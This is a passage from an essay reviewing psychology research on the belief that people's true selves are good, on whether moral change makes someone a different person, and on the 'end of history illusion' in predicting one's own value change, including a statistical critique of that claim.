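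A simpler explanation is that people like to think well of themselves and of humanity. Guenther and colleagues (2023) describe how positively people evaluate themselves, especially on qualities that matter to them. This explains Zhang and Alicke's results well, but it explains much less well why people, even misanthropes, think well of strangers. It also can't easily explain the nonhuman cases since, as Strohminger and colleagues remark, hardly anyone needs to believe that all conferences are good deep down.

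However, a broader preference for anything positive does seem to play some part. In *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Perceptions of Moral Goodness and Knowledge*, Christy, Kim and colleagues (2017) had 248 students read a favorable or unfavorable description of someone's roommate. The description concerned either his morals or his competence. The students felt they knew his true self better when the description was favorable, and also when it was about morals. Both effects were small and about the same size, and neither depended on the other. So a good trait seems to reveal something about a person even if it isn't a moral one, though a moral one reveals more. This evidence is only indirect, because the students rated how well they knew the roommate's true self, not what was in it.

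Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, offer an account that does not require observers to think people are good inside. They wrote four stories about Tom, a racist who sees a Black man fall in the street. In two of them, Tom acts on his beliefs and spits on the man. In the other two, he goes against his beliefs and helps the man up. In each pair, one Tom was raised as a racist on an isolated island, while the other was taught to respect everyone and chose racism as an adult. Each of 307 participants read one story, then rated from 1 to 7 how much blame or praise Tom deserved and how much the act expressed his true self.

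The racist upbringing reduced blame for spitting from 6.6 to 5.5, and participants also thought the act expressed less of Tom's true self. It did not reduce praise for helping, which averaged 4.9 for the Tom raised as a racist and 4.3 for the Tom who had chosen racism, nor did it make helping seem less expressive of him. The true-self ratings statistically accounted for part of this asymmetry. These results fit a belief in a good true self, but participants blamed the Tom who had chosen racism very heavily for spitting and praised him only moderately for helping. Faraci and Shoemaker argue that one would expect the reverse if participants had thought he was good underneath.

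Faraci and Shoemaker propose that observers give people the benefit of the doubt. When something outside a person's control could explain a bad act, such as a terrible childhood or a surge of rage, observers treat the act as less fully his. Otherwise, they hold it against him. The same idea could explain why conservatives and liberals disagree about the preacher who fought his attraction to men, since conservatives can blame unruly feelings and liberals can blame his upbringing. Faraci and Shoemaker leave open whether observers are charitable because they believe in a good true self or for some other reason.

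Their evidence against the simpler view has other possible explanations. The Tom who spits is acting on his convictions and the Tom who helps is defying his, so participants could have found the help less expressive of him for that reason alone. Spitting on someone who has fallen may also be worse than helping him up is good. Faraci and Shoemaker concede that they can't rule this out, but point to a well-known experiment about a company chairman who doesn't care about the environment. He has no excuse, and people judge him uncharitably, saying that he harmed the environment intentionally when his policy damages it but not that he helped it intentionally when his policy benefits it.

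The misanthropes are a problem for this account too, because wary people should be slower to make excuses for strangers. So is the nation with good and bad laws, because it had no upbringing that could excuse the bad ones. But the benefit of the doubt explains why Tom's upbringing matters when he spits, which essentialism alone does not. The explanations are compatible, and Strohminger herself suggested in the 2017 discussion that the belief may have several causes, including culture and the evolution of morality as well as essentialism. If charity explains much of the effect, the effect should shrink when the observer is the victim. Faraci and Shoemaker suspect that it would, and note that all these participants were judging wrongs done to somebody else.

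### Whether there is a true self to find

Some psychologists, most famously Carl Rogers, have held that the true self really exists beneath a person's "false front". Strohminger and colleagues think it is a fiction, though possibly a useful one, for two reasons. First, a scientific concept has to pick out the same thing for different observers, but the contents of the true self depend on the observer. Liberals and conservatives who disagree about one man's true self do not seem to be detecting a fact about him. Second, it has to be possible to find out that a claim about a scientific concept is false. People will say that a cruel and miserable man is good deep down even if he has never shown it, and since the true self can stay hidden indefinitely, nothing he does could prove them wrong.

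*Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, a reply to their paper from the International Cognition & Culture Institute, argues that people can be badly wrong about something real. The Vikings thought lightning came from Thor, but their word for it still referred to lightning. Similarly, "true self" might refer to desires, perhaps unconscious, that aim at a meaningful life, even if people wrongly think of them as immaterial or unchanging. Researchers could study these desires by asking people what gives their lives meaning, or what they regret on their deathbeds. According to the commentary, observers disagree about someone's true self because they can't see that person's deepest moral sense, and their best guess may be that it resembles their own.

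This is a fair reply to the charge that the true self could never be studied, although the deathbed regrets come from one nurse's recollections, and a dying person's view of their life is not obviously more authentic than the view they held at forty. The reply about disagreement is weaker because it depends on the desires that make life meaningful nearly always being the ones people consider virtuous, and the commentary offers little evidence for this. Guesswork would explain why observers project their own morals onto a stranger, but not why they would usually be right. Observers who were only guessing should also stop once they know what the stranger cares about, but participants who read about the preacher had been told what he cared about and still projected their own morals onto him.

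A defender could instead give up the idea that the true self must be good. Many philosophers of responsibility already do. Faraci and Shoemaker explain that some identify the "deep self" with what a person cares about and others with the person's considered judgments, while Shoemaker himself accepts both. Observers with opposite morals could in principle agree on what someone cares about, and could discover that they had been mistaken about it. A deep self of this kind might well exist, but a committed racist would have a racist one, so its existence would not support the hope that an idealizing process would uncover something good that was there from the start.

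## Whether a person whose morals change is still seen as the same person

Suppose an idealizing process turned a committed racist into an egalitarian. Whether the change came from his true self is a separate question from whether he is still the same person. Someone who thinks the racism was part of his true self may still regard the egalitarian as the same man, with the same mother and the same debts. Proposals to act on a person's extrapolated values assume that the person survives the process, since otherwise the values would be someone else's.

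The phrase "the same person" can mean one and the same individual, which is called numerical identity, or it can mean a similar person, and similarity is a matter of degree. Identical twins are very similar but are two people. A woman of fifty has little in common with the baby she once was, but they are one person.

Strohminger and colleagues use judgments about identity as evidence about the true self. Changing a central feature of a concept alters its identity more than changing a peripheral one, so the traits whose change most disrupts a person's identity should be the ones people consider central. Researchers can use this reasoning to show that people consider morality central, but to show that people also think the true self is good, they have to compare changes for the better with changes for the worse.

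### Which losses change a person most

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with Americans. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who suffers a severe head injury in 2049. Doctors replace the damaged parts of his brain with spare tissue. In one version, Jim then thinks and acts just as he did before. In each of the others, he loses either the ability to recognize objects, all his desires, every memory of his life before the accident, or his moral conscience. Participants rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

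Ratings averaged 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when Jim could no longer recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his desires or his memories, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. It is striking that conscience mattered more than memory, because philosophers since John Locke have often thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. But the scale's neutral point was 4, so an average of 4.8 means either that most participants mildly doubted that this was Jim, or that some flatly denied it and others did not.

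Three of the other experiments covered many more traits:

- 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait, from 0 (the same person as before) to 100 (completely different).
- 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each of his traits would go with it.
- 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen 40 years earlier, and rated from 0 to 100 how far each change in him had altered his true self.

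| Kind of trait | Pill (0 to 100) | Soul (1 to 7) | Old friend (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 4.73 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | not included | 45.3 |
| Basic cognition | not included | not included | 38.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 4.21 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 4.14 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 2.36 | 29.7 |

Morality ranked first every time, and in the soul experiment it did so whether or not participants believed in souls. Scores within memory varied widely. A pill that erased cherished memories of one's parents scored 53.4, but one that erased memories of commuting scored only 21.7. Similarly, losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69.0, compared with 18.9 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that people care most about the traits that matter in relationships, and that morality ranks highest because we use it to judge whom we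 can trust.

In the remaining experiment, 118 people imagined that someone's true self had survived reincarnation, and chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived with it. They chose every one of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten non-moral ones. For example, they chose honesty in 89 percent of the pairs that included it, and intelligence in 38 percent. People consider intelligence more desirable than compassion, so participants were not simply picking the traits they liked best.

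The detailed scores fit poorly with the idea that becoming good only reveals what was already there. People thought that pills curing psychopathy (73.6) and pedophilia (70.4) would change someone most, more than a pill that destroyed empathy (64.3). Among the moral changes in the old friend, the seven for the worse average about 65 and the seven for the better about 60, if we count becoming spiritual as an improvement. So participants thought that becoming honest or generous would alter the friend's true self nearly as much as becoming selfish or hypocritical. They also expected evil to follow a man's soul into a new body almost as reliably as honesty. The good and bad changes were not matched for size, so these scores can't settle whether direction matters, but they suggest that people can see a moral improvement as a very deep change.

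Feldman and Wong (2025) repeated the work in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* and added comparisons of morality with ideology and religion. Their title describes the replication as successful, and FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, also describes it as successful in its atlas of replications.

### When Phineas gets worse, and when he gets better

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker. He had been mild and responsible, but people who knew him said he was afterwards impulsive, foul-tempered and "no longer Gage". Historians now doubt parts of this story, and according to the British magazine The Psychologist, some think he later made an impressive recovery. Many people have still concluded from it, as a thought experiment, that a big enough change in character can end one person and begin another.

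Tobia (2015) suspected that the size of the change was only part of the explanation, because Gage had also changed for the worse. He wrote one version in which Phineas is extremely kind before the accident and cruel after it, and another in which he changes from cruel to kind. Knobe reproduces the first version in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*. Participants then marked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they agreed with Art, who thinks that the man has changed in some respects but is still the same person, or with Bart, who thinks that he is a different person.

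Tobia suspected the same of a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates, which he intends to give to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to when he is older. When he does ask, she may feel that the older man cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one. In *Gauging Personal Identity*, a piece for the LSE, Tobia explains that readers may see two people partly because the nobleman gets worse. He tested this with a second version, in which the young man starts out opposed to socialism.

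Moral improvement disrupts identity less than moral decline, according to Strohminger and colleagues' summary of Tobia's findings. A change from kind to cruel is nominally as large as one from cruel to kind, so size alone cannot explain the difference. We would expect this difference if people believe that the true self is good. But, as in the true-self experiments, readers may have imagined different causes for the two changes. An iron rod through the brain is an obvious explanation for Phineas becoming cruel, so readers may have attributed his cruelty to the injury rather than to him. The injury is a much less obvious explanation for kindness, and some readers may have supposed that nearly dying made him think about his life.

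Taylor, Kalbach and Rose argue in a research poster that all of this work has overlooked purpose, meaning what a person's life is for. One of their characters is Stanley, a hacker of bad character who is injured in an accident. Versions of the story vary whether he keeps his purpose and whether he keeps his moral character. They report that across three studies, purpose directly affected judgments about whether someone was the same person, but morality did not. If they are right, participants may have thought Jim was no longer the same person without his conscience mainly because they saw being good as part of a person's purpose. A scientist whose extrapolated values differed greatly from her present ones might also still seem like herself as long as science remained her purpose.

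### Imagining a change in oneself

Participants who judged Jim and Phineas were judging other people. Strohminger and Nichols point out that someone who lost all their memories might feel far more adrift than their friends would think. In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) therefore asked 103 American adults about themselves as well as about a stranger called Chris. Participants imagined a pill that changed only one belief, memory or preference, then rated how much the person would change, from 0 (the same person as before) to 100 (completely different). The moral beliefs were either widely shared, like those about murder, or contested, like those about abortion.

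| What the pill changes | Change in oneself | Change in Chris |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral beliefs | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| Contested moral beliefs | 35.1 | 35.9 |
| Memories | 35.5 | 35.9 |
| Preferences | 27.9 | 27.3 |

People judged themselves and Chris in almost the same way. They also thought neither would change very much, with every average below the middle of the scale. Contested moral beliefs mattered no more than memories. Widely shared moral beliefs did not reliably matter more than memories in this experiment, although they did in a second one with 266 people. Heiphetz and colleagues suggest that moral traits may have a stronger effect than moral beliefs because a word like "criminal" seems to describe what someone is. Extrapolated values are probably closer to beliefs than to traits. If so, the high scores for traits such as psychopathy exaggerate how much a change in values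 would make someone seem like a different person.

The gap between shared and contested beliefs is encouraging for defenders of extrapolated values, because one might expect more information to change people's minds about abortion or immigration sooner than about murder. But the gap may partly be another effect of the direction of change. Someone who changes their mind about abortion could come to accept it or to oppose it, whereas nearly everyone who changed their mind about murder would be coming to accept it. Heiphetz and colleagues did not tell participants which way the beliefs changed, and they acknowledge that people may have imagined different kinds of change for different beliefs.

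Heiphetz and colleagues suggest that giving up a widely shared belief, such as that stealing is wrong, would harm a person's relationships more than changing sides on a contested issue such as abortion. In a third experiment, 115 people rated how important each belief was to them and how much changing it would affect their relationships. Controlling for relationships cut the gap between shared and contested beliefs from 17 points to about 8, and controlling for importance instead cut it to about 10. Heiphetz and colleagues favor the social explanation because importance no longer reliably predicted the answers when they considered both factors together. But each factor alone reduced the gap by a similar amount, so the evidence for preferring one explanation is weak.

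How much the person cared about what changed also seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who were told that the pill had affected only things Chris cared about very deeply rated the change in Chris at 49.8 on average, compared with 39.7 among those told that it had affected things Chris cared little about. People who are strongly committed to their present values may therefore have the most trouble recognizing themselves in different ones.

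Molouki and Bartels (2017) studied the direction of change in people's own lives and, as Strohminger and colleagues report, also found that improvement disrupted identity less than decline did. Decline was very disruptive for people who expected to improve, but less so for people who expected to get worse. Improvement may therefore be less disruptive partly because people expect it. They might not expect to adopt an extrapolated value, even if it were an excellent one. For example, someone might expect to grow more patient and generous with age, but not expect to start caring about the suffering of insects.

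### Relatives of people with dementia

The participants in these experiments had not seen anyone lose their conscience. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) looked for people who had by posting notices in online support groups for the families and friends of patients with three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy, honesty and concern for social rules. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly impairs control of the muscles, and served as a comparison. Of the 248 people who completed the survey, 76 described a patient with frontotemporal dementia, 114 one with Alzheimer's and 58 one with ALS. Three quarters described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

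Four questions concerned the patient's identity, and a fifth asked how far the illness interfered with daily life. The average answers were as follows:

| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Are the changes superficial or deep? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
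| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How far does the illness impair daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

All three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree, but frontotemporal dementia weakened relatives' sense that the patient was still the same person the most. Even so, its average of 2.99 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, and to most of these relatives the patient seemed partly the person they knew.

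To find out which symptoms were responsible, the researchers had relatives rate how much the patient had changed on a list of traits since falling ill. They combined the fifteen most moral traits into one measure and the fifteen least moral into another, which they called personality. They then estimated how well each measure predicted identity change, controlling for the other measure, memory loss, language problems, movement problems, depression and length of illness. Moral change was by far the best predictor. For each additional standard deviation of moral change, relatives reported 0.73 standard deviations more identity change. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), while memory loss and personality change had no measurable effect.

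Memory loss may have predicted less well than moral change partly because it was measured with a single rating, which is much less precise than the fifteen ratings used for moral traits. But the number of ratings cannot explain why personality, which also had fifteen, predicted so poorly.

A more serious problem is that each relative answered all the questions at one time, on average eight years after first noticing symptoms, and the study had no record of what the patients had been like before. A wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger may remember him as kinder than he was and rate his present behavior more harshly. Her answers would then link moral change to identity change even if her sense of estrangement came first. The same doubt applies to the finding that identity change accounted for the damage the diseases had done to relationships, since a failing relationship may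 also make someone seem like a different person. Questioning families soon after diagnosis and again each year could separate these possibilities much better.

The sample was also unusual. Participants came from support groups, whose members may be having a harder time than other relatives. 85 percent were women, and about a fifth of those who began the survey did not finish it. Dementia also damages the brain and rarely changes people for the better. The survey is good evidence that a loss of moral capacities can make a loved one seem unfamiliar, but it cannot show how families would respond to someone whose morals had changed through learning and reflection.

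### A different person, or just different?

Starmans and Bloom (2018) think psychologists have misread answers like these, mistaking reports of dissimilarity for reports that numerical identity has been lost. When people say that Jim is not the same person without his conscience, they may mean only that he has become very unlike his old self. Similarly, people say that a friend came back from the war a different man without thinking that the man who left no longer exists.

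The rating scales make it plausible that participants are judging similarity rather than numerical identity. A person can be 60 percent different from before, but it is hard to see how anyone could be 60 percent numerically distinct. Strohminger and Nichols reply to a similar worry by citing research in which people judge that someone who changes can partly survive, which suggests that the ordinary notion of identity comes in degrees. But people would give the same answers if they were thinking about similarity. Everyday descriptions are just as ambiguous. One woman whose husband had dementia said it was "as if" someone else had crawled into his skin. Strohminger says in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* that moral damage can make a person "unrecognizable", but someone unrecognizable could still be the same person.

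Tobia's experiment provides the best reply to this objection. Art says that the man is different in some respects but still the same person, so participants who noticed only a dissimilarity should have sided with Art. And if they were judging similarity, a change from cruel to kind should have counted as much as the reverse. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. People may think that becoming cruel is the bigger change, in which case similarity could explain the asymmetry. Participants who sided with Bart may also have been speaking loosely, as the friends of the returning soldier do.

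It would help to know whether people act on these judgments. If they really think that Phineas is gone, they should hesitate to hold the new man to the old one's promises. Tobia's follow-up paper, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, presents an experiment suggesting that the direction of a change also affects ethical judgments of this kind, which might include judgments about advance directives, the instructions people leave for their medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide. But these judgments could depend on the direction of the change for other reasons, such as sympathy for the kind man who wrote the instructions. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on the paper also includes the objection that if a directive lapsed whenever patients were no longer themselves, no directive would ever apply.

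The weaker reading, on which participants report a deep dissimilarity, is more useful for understanding whether a person owns a value. Numerical identity matters up to a point, because if A+ were literally someone else, his wishes would be no more A's own than a wise stranger's. But being the same individual is not enough. The nobleman takes precautions because he expects to be the man who will inherit the land and want to keep it, yet he disowns that man's values. A person can also own a value that would make him very different, as when a violent man who longs to be gentle hopes to become almost unrecognizable. So even if Starmans and Bloom are right, the experiments still show which changes people find deep, and those changes are the most likely to make extrapolated values look foreign. Whether people would also reject the values depends on what they think of the change.

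Almost all of these participants were outside observers, and the stories rarely mention what the changed person thinks. According to The Brains Blog, Jennifer Rowe suggests in her commentary on Tobia that people might be more willing to see the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced the changes in his character. If she is right, embracing their new values helps a changed person seem like the same person to others.

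## Surveys comparing predicted with remembered value change

The young nobleman in Parfit's story foresees that his ideals will fade, but other people may not foresee such changes. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, concluded from surveys of more than 19,000 people that adults of every age underestimate how much their personalities, values and preferences will change. Most of the surveys share a mathematical flaw that makes them much weaker evidence than they seem. If the conclusion is nevertheless right, many people would be surprised by their own values ten years from now, even without anything like an idealizing process.

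### Predictors and reporters

Quoidbach and colleagues compared some people's predictions of how their values would change with other people's memories of how theirs had changed. The most direct test would be to ask people to predict their values and ask the same people again ten years later. In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of the ten Schwartz values, which include security, success and hedonism. Some of them, the predictors, then rated the values again as they expected to in ten years, while the others, the reporters, rated them as they would have ten years earlier. The researchers measured each person's absolute change, which is the size of the difference between the two sets of ratings, regardless of direction.

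They then compared predictors of each age with reporters ten years older. A 30-year-old predictor and a 40-year-old reporter both describe the decade from 30 to 40, although they are different people and live through it at different times. Matching the ages matters because people change more at some ages than at others. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further increase over the next ten. Research on aging has found roughly the same pattern, so comparing each person's reported past change with their predicted future change could make an accurate expectation look like an illusion.

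Two other large studies used the same design. In one, 7,519 people completed a ten-item personality questionnaire. In the other, 7,130 people named their best friend, their favorite hobby, and their favorite kinds of music, vacation and food. They then said whether each had been different ten years earlier, or would be different ten years later.

The table gives the difference between predictors and reporters as a standardized coefficient, adjusted for age. It is 0 if the two groups gave the same answers and negative if predictors expected less change than reporters remembered. The last column compares only predictors aged 50 and over with reporters aged 60 and over.

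| Study | People | Measure of change | All ages | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | Absolute change, averaged over five traits | −0.14 | Gap did not vary with age |
| Values | 2,717 | Absolute change in ten values | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | Number of five favorites that differ | −0.19 | −0.08 |

Values showed by far the largest gap. The gap narrowed with age but was still substantial in the oldest group, and it appeared in both men and women. However, the participants were not typical of the public, since they came through the website of a French television show about happiness and about 80 percent were women.

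### The check against real personality change

A gap between predicted and remembered change could mean that people predict too little change, remember too much, or both. Faulty memory is an obvious possibility. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (Guo and Spina, 2019) describes research in which students who had taken a skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. The students believed the course had worked and adjusted their memories to fit that belief.

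Quoidbach and colleagues checked which group was wrong about personality using a survey of 3,808 American adults who had completed a personality questionnaire in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. The intraclass correlation between the Americans' two sets of scores was 0.52, where 1 means exact agreement and lower values mean less agreement. Among the French participants, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. Remembered change was therefore about as large as real change, while predicted change was smaller.

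The figures of 0.52 and 0.51 nearly match, but they come from different people in different countries who answered different questionnaires. Even someone who has not changed will answer a questionnaire slightly differently on two occasions. The Americans answered ten years apart, so this noise counted as change, while the French participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting and could keep them consistent. Real change was probably smaller than 0.52, which would mean that the reporters exaggerated and that the predictors were more accurate than they appear.

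Quoidbach and colleagues made no such check for values, and the personality result may not carry over to them. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compares laypeople's beliefs about change with data from people followed over time. Laypeople underestimated change in personality traits in nearly every comparison, but change in self and identity variables in only 14 to 36 percent of comparisons, depending on how the researchers measured change.

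### Ellenberg's criticism

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg argued on his blog that the researchers had compared two different quantities. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (Psychological Statistics, 2013), in which a psychologist restates the argument, quotes him as calling this "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake".

Let c be a person's score today and X the score the same person will have in ten years. A predictor does not know X, but has some idea of what it might be and how likely each possibility is. Write E for the average over these possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. When the questionnaire demands a single number, a sensible predictor gives the average expectation, E[X]. The researchers then record the distance between that number and today's score:

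|E[X] − c|

Reporters are in a different position, because their decade is over and each of them has ended up somewhere in particular. Averaging the distances they have moved gives

E|X − c|

Now suppose that the predictors judge the possibilities perfectly and the reporters remember perfectly. The two quantities can still differ, and the first can never be the larger:

|E[X] − c| ≤ E|X − c|

Any change X − c lies between −|X − c| and |X − c|. The same is true of the averages, so E[X] − c lies between −E|X − c| and E|X − c|. Its size, |E[X] − c|, is therefore at most E|X − c|. The two are equal only if every possible change goes in the same direction.

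Psychological Statistics gives the example of someone who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points over the next ten years, but has no idea which way. She will end up at either 35 or 65. Her best single prediction is the average, 50, so the researchers record a predicted change of 0. Ten years later, people like her will all have moved 15 points, and the researchers will record a remembered change of 15. The gap between the two figures looks like a severe illusion even though nobody has made a mistake.

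If she has some idea which direction she will move, the gap shrinks but doesn't close. Suppose she thinks she has a 70 percent chance of reaching 65 and a 30 percent chance of falling to 35. Her average expectation is 56, so the researchers record a predicted change of 6, still much less than 15.

mathbabe's *I wish I knew now what I'll know then* (2013), a blog post from the day the paper came out, makes the same point without the algebra. We don't know whether we will become more or less conservative, or more or less irritable, so our best guess about our future selves may be our present selves. The post also describes an exception. Its author expects to be more patient in ten years, and much wiser about raising teenage sons. Where people can tell which way they are heading, as she thinks she can, the two quantities come close together and Ellenberg's criticism loses its force.

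The criticism seems to apply especially to values. A 25-year-old may be fairly sure that work and children will change her priorities without knowing whether success will matter more to her or less. If she leaves her rating where it is, the researchers will count her as expecting no change. The gap also narrows with age, which fits this account because older people usually face fewer large uncertainties. The comparison with real personality change doesn't answer the criticism, because a person's best guess will normally be closer to their current score than the real outcome is. We would therefore expect predicted scores to correlate more strongly with current scores than real later scores do, even if people predicted the future as well as anyone could.

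The criticism assumes that predictors respond to uncertainty by giving an average, and it does not show that people foresee change accurately. Some predictors may instead have pictured one future, perhaps as a more outgoing person, and answered 65. If everyone did this, and their pictures were realistic, predicted change would match reported change. Reporters may also be unsure which way they have changed, in which case they too would tend to give their present scores. Nobody knows how the participants arrived at their answers, but because accurate predictors could produce the same gap, the gap alone is poor evidence that people are wrong about how much they will change.

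### Best friends and favorite foods

Quoidbach and colleagues included the study of preferences because they thought people would remember simple facts reliably. Someone who recalls having a different best friend ten years ago is probably right. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that they cite no data for this assumption, but it is plausible. The greater difficulty is a version of Ellenberg's problem.

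Suppose each of a person's five preferences has a 40 percent chance of changing over the next ten years. The person has to predict each one separately, and the best guess for each is "the same", because that has a 60 percent chance of being right. The best set of guesses therefore contains no changes. Ten years later, people in this position will report an average of two changes, and researchers would conclude that they had expected nothing to change, even though they had judged the odds perfectly.

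Participants originally answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt. Quoidbach and colleagues reduced these answers to "same" or "different" for clarity. The paper's supplement gives a coefficient of only −0.06 on the original scale, compared with −0.19 after the simplification. The simplified version counted someone who leaned only slightly toward "the same" as fully expecting no change, and predictors probably leaned this way more often than reporters, who were describing something that had already happened. The smaller effect was still statistically significant, but in a sample of more than 7,000 even a tiny difference can be. A coefficient of 0.06 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's answers.

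### Reanalyses of the public data

Quoidbach and colleagues archived their raw data publicly, and commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalyzed it. A post on Psychological Statistics reports that the illusion "largely disappears" when the data are analyzed correctly, though only some of the data sets allow this. The post gives no figures, and blog comments are not peer reviewed, so the reanalysis is more a reason to doubt the size of the original effects than a new estimate of them. The post also speculates that any real effect is much smaller and more fragile than the paper suggests, because people see plenty of evidence of change in themselves and others.

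One way to avoid the flaw is to measure directional change, which keeps the plus or minus sign. Suppose 30-year-olds expect security to become more important to them by an average of half a point, and 40-year-olds remember it becoming more important by the same average amount. If the 40-year-olds remember correctly, the 30-year-olds as a group have predicted the trend correctly. Uncertainty about direction doesn't distort this comparison, because gains and losses cancel in both groups.

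But a group can be right about the average direction of change while each member greatly underestimates how far he or she will move from that average. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) made this point in an exchange about life satisfaction, and Busseri and Harris (2020), on the other side, also traced the disagreement to the choice between directional and absolute change. To test the original claim fairly, researchers have to ask people how much they expect to change, regardless of direction.

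### Asking people directly how much they will change

One of the follow-up studies to the personality survey came close to doing this. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person over the last 10 years", how much they would change over the next ten, or both. Someone who expects to move 15 points in an unknown direction can answer that she expects to change a lot. Even so, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered (p = 0.007). In another follow-up, 613 people both recalled their past personality and predicted their future one. This study shows that the main result wasn't simply due to the two groups reading words like "agreeable" differently, but participants still had to predict specific scores, so they couldn't report that they expected to change in an unknown direction.

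The direct question is the best evidence in the paper that people expect too little change, though it is far from conclusive. The paper does not include the length of the answer scale, so the coefficient of −0.74 gives little idea of the gap's size. Jarrett thinks the question does not fully solve the problem of direction. Some participants may have answered by imagining their most likely future self and judging how different that person seemed, which would bring the problem back. The reporters may also have exaggerated how much they had changed. And since the question was about changing "as a person", it did not measure change in values specifically.

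Guo and Spina did ask directly about values. They had 82 students at a British university and 135 at a university in Macau rate how much their values had changed over the past ten years, or would change over the next ten, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). They also repeated the earlier method with the Schwartz values, which participants rated from −1 to 7.

| Change over ten years | British, past | British, future | Chinese, past | Chinese, future |
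|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question (1 to 7) | 5.10 | 3.83 | 4.68 | 4.67 |
| Absolute change in ratings of Schwartz values | 1.61 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The British students expected much less change than they remembered, even on the direct question, to which Ellenberg's criticism barely applies. But that may be reasonable. They averaged 22 years of age, so they were comparing the years since they were about 12 with the years until they would be about 32, and adolescence probably changes people's values more than the decade after it. Quoidbach and colleagues would have compared the students' predictions with the change remembered by people ten years older, but Guo and Spina did not.

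Age can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese students were even younger and expected as much change as they remembered. Guo and Spina suggest that the past feels closer to Chinese people, and that people who feel less time has passed assume less has changed. In further studies, they found that differences in how distant the past and future felt statistically accounted for the cultural difference. On the ratings of Schwartz values, the two groups predicted almost exactly the same amount of change and differed only in how much they remembered. This suggests that part of the gap comes from how people remember the past. The results from the direct question are more mixed, because the Chinese students also expected more future change than the British did.

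### The price of a concert

In their last study, Quoidbach and colleagues tested whether expecting too little change leads people to overpay. They asked some of 170 online participants to name their current favorite band and say how much they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. The others named their favorite band from ten years ago and said how much they would pay to see it perform in the coming week. The first group offered an average of $129, 61 percent more than the second group's $80.

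Using prices avoids the problem of averaging distances. A person who thinks she is equally likely to love a band in ten years or be bored by it can lower her offer accordingly. But Jarrett notes that people know things about a former favorite that they cannot yet know about a current one. The band may have made poor albums since, so some of the fall in price may reflect what the band did rather than a change in the listener. People may also have already seen the former favorite many times. The participants paid nothing and only said what they thought they would spend. A taste in music can also fade without any change in what a person considers important in life.

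### Projection bias

Quoidbach and colleagues offer two explanations for the illusion. People may be reluctant to think that they will change because they like to believe that their personalities are attractive and their values admirable. Or, because imagining a future self is harder than remembering a past one, people may take this difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. Jarrett objects that the first explanation ignores how many people doubt themselves.

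An older theory from economics explains more exactly how present tastes could distort predictions. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. Someone who orders dinner while hungry knows that she will be less hungry later, but still orders too much.

In their model, how much a person enjoys something depends on the thing itself, g, and on the person's state, which might be hunger, habit or mood. Let u(g, s) be the enjoyment she will really get from it in her future state s, and u(g, s′) the enjoyment she would get in her present state s′. Her prediction, ũ, is a mixture of the two:

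ũ(g, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(g, s) + α · u(g, s′)

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the bias. At 0 she predicts her future enjoyment correctly, and at 1 she assumes that her tastes will not change. Suppose a bag of chips is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 4 when she is full. If she is hungry now, will be full later, and has an α of 0.3, she predicts that the chips will be worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 to her later. She correctly expects to enjoy them less than she would now, but overestimates how much she will enjoy them.

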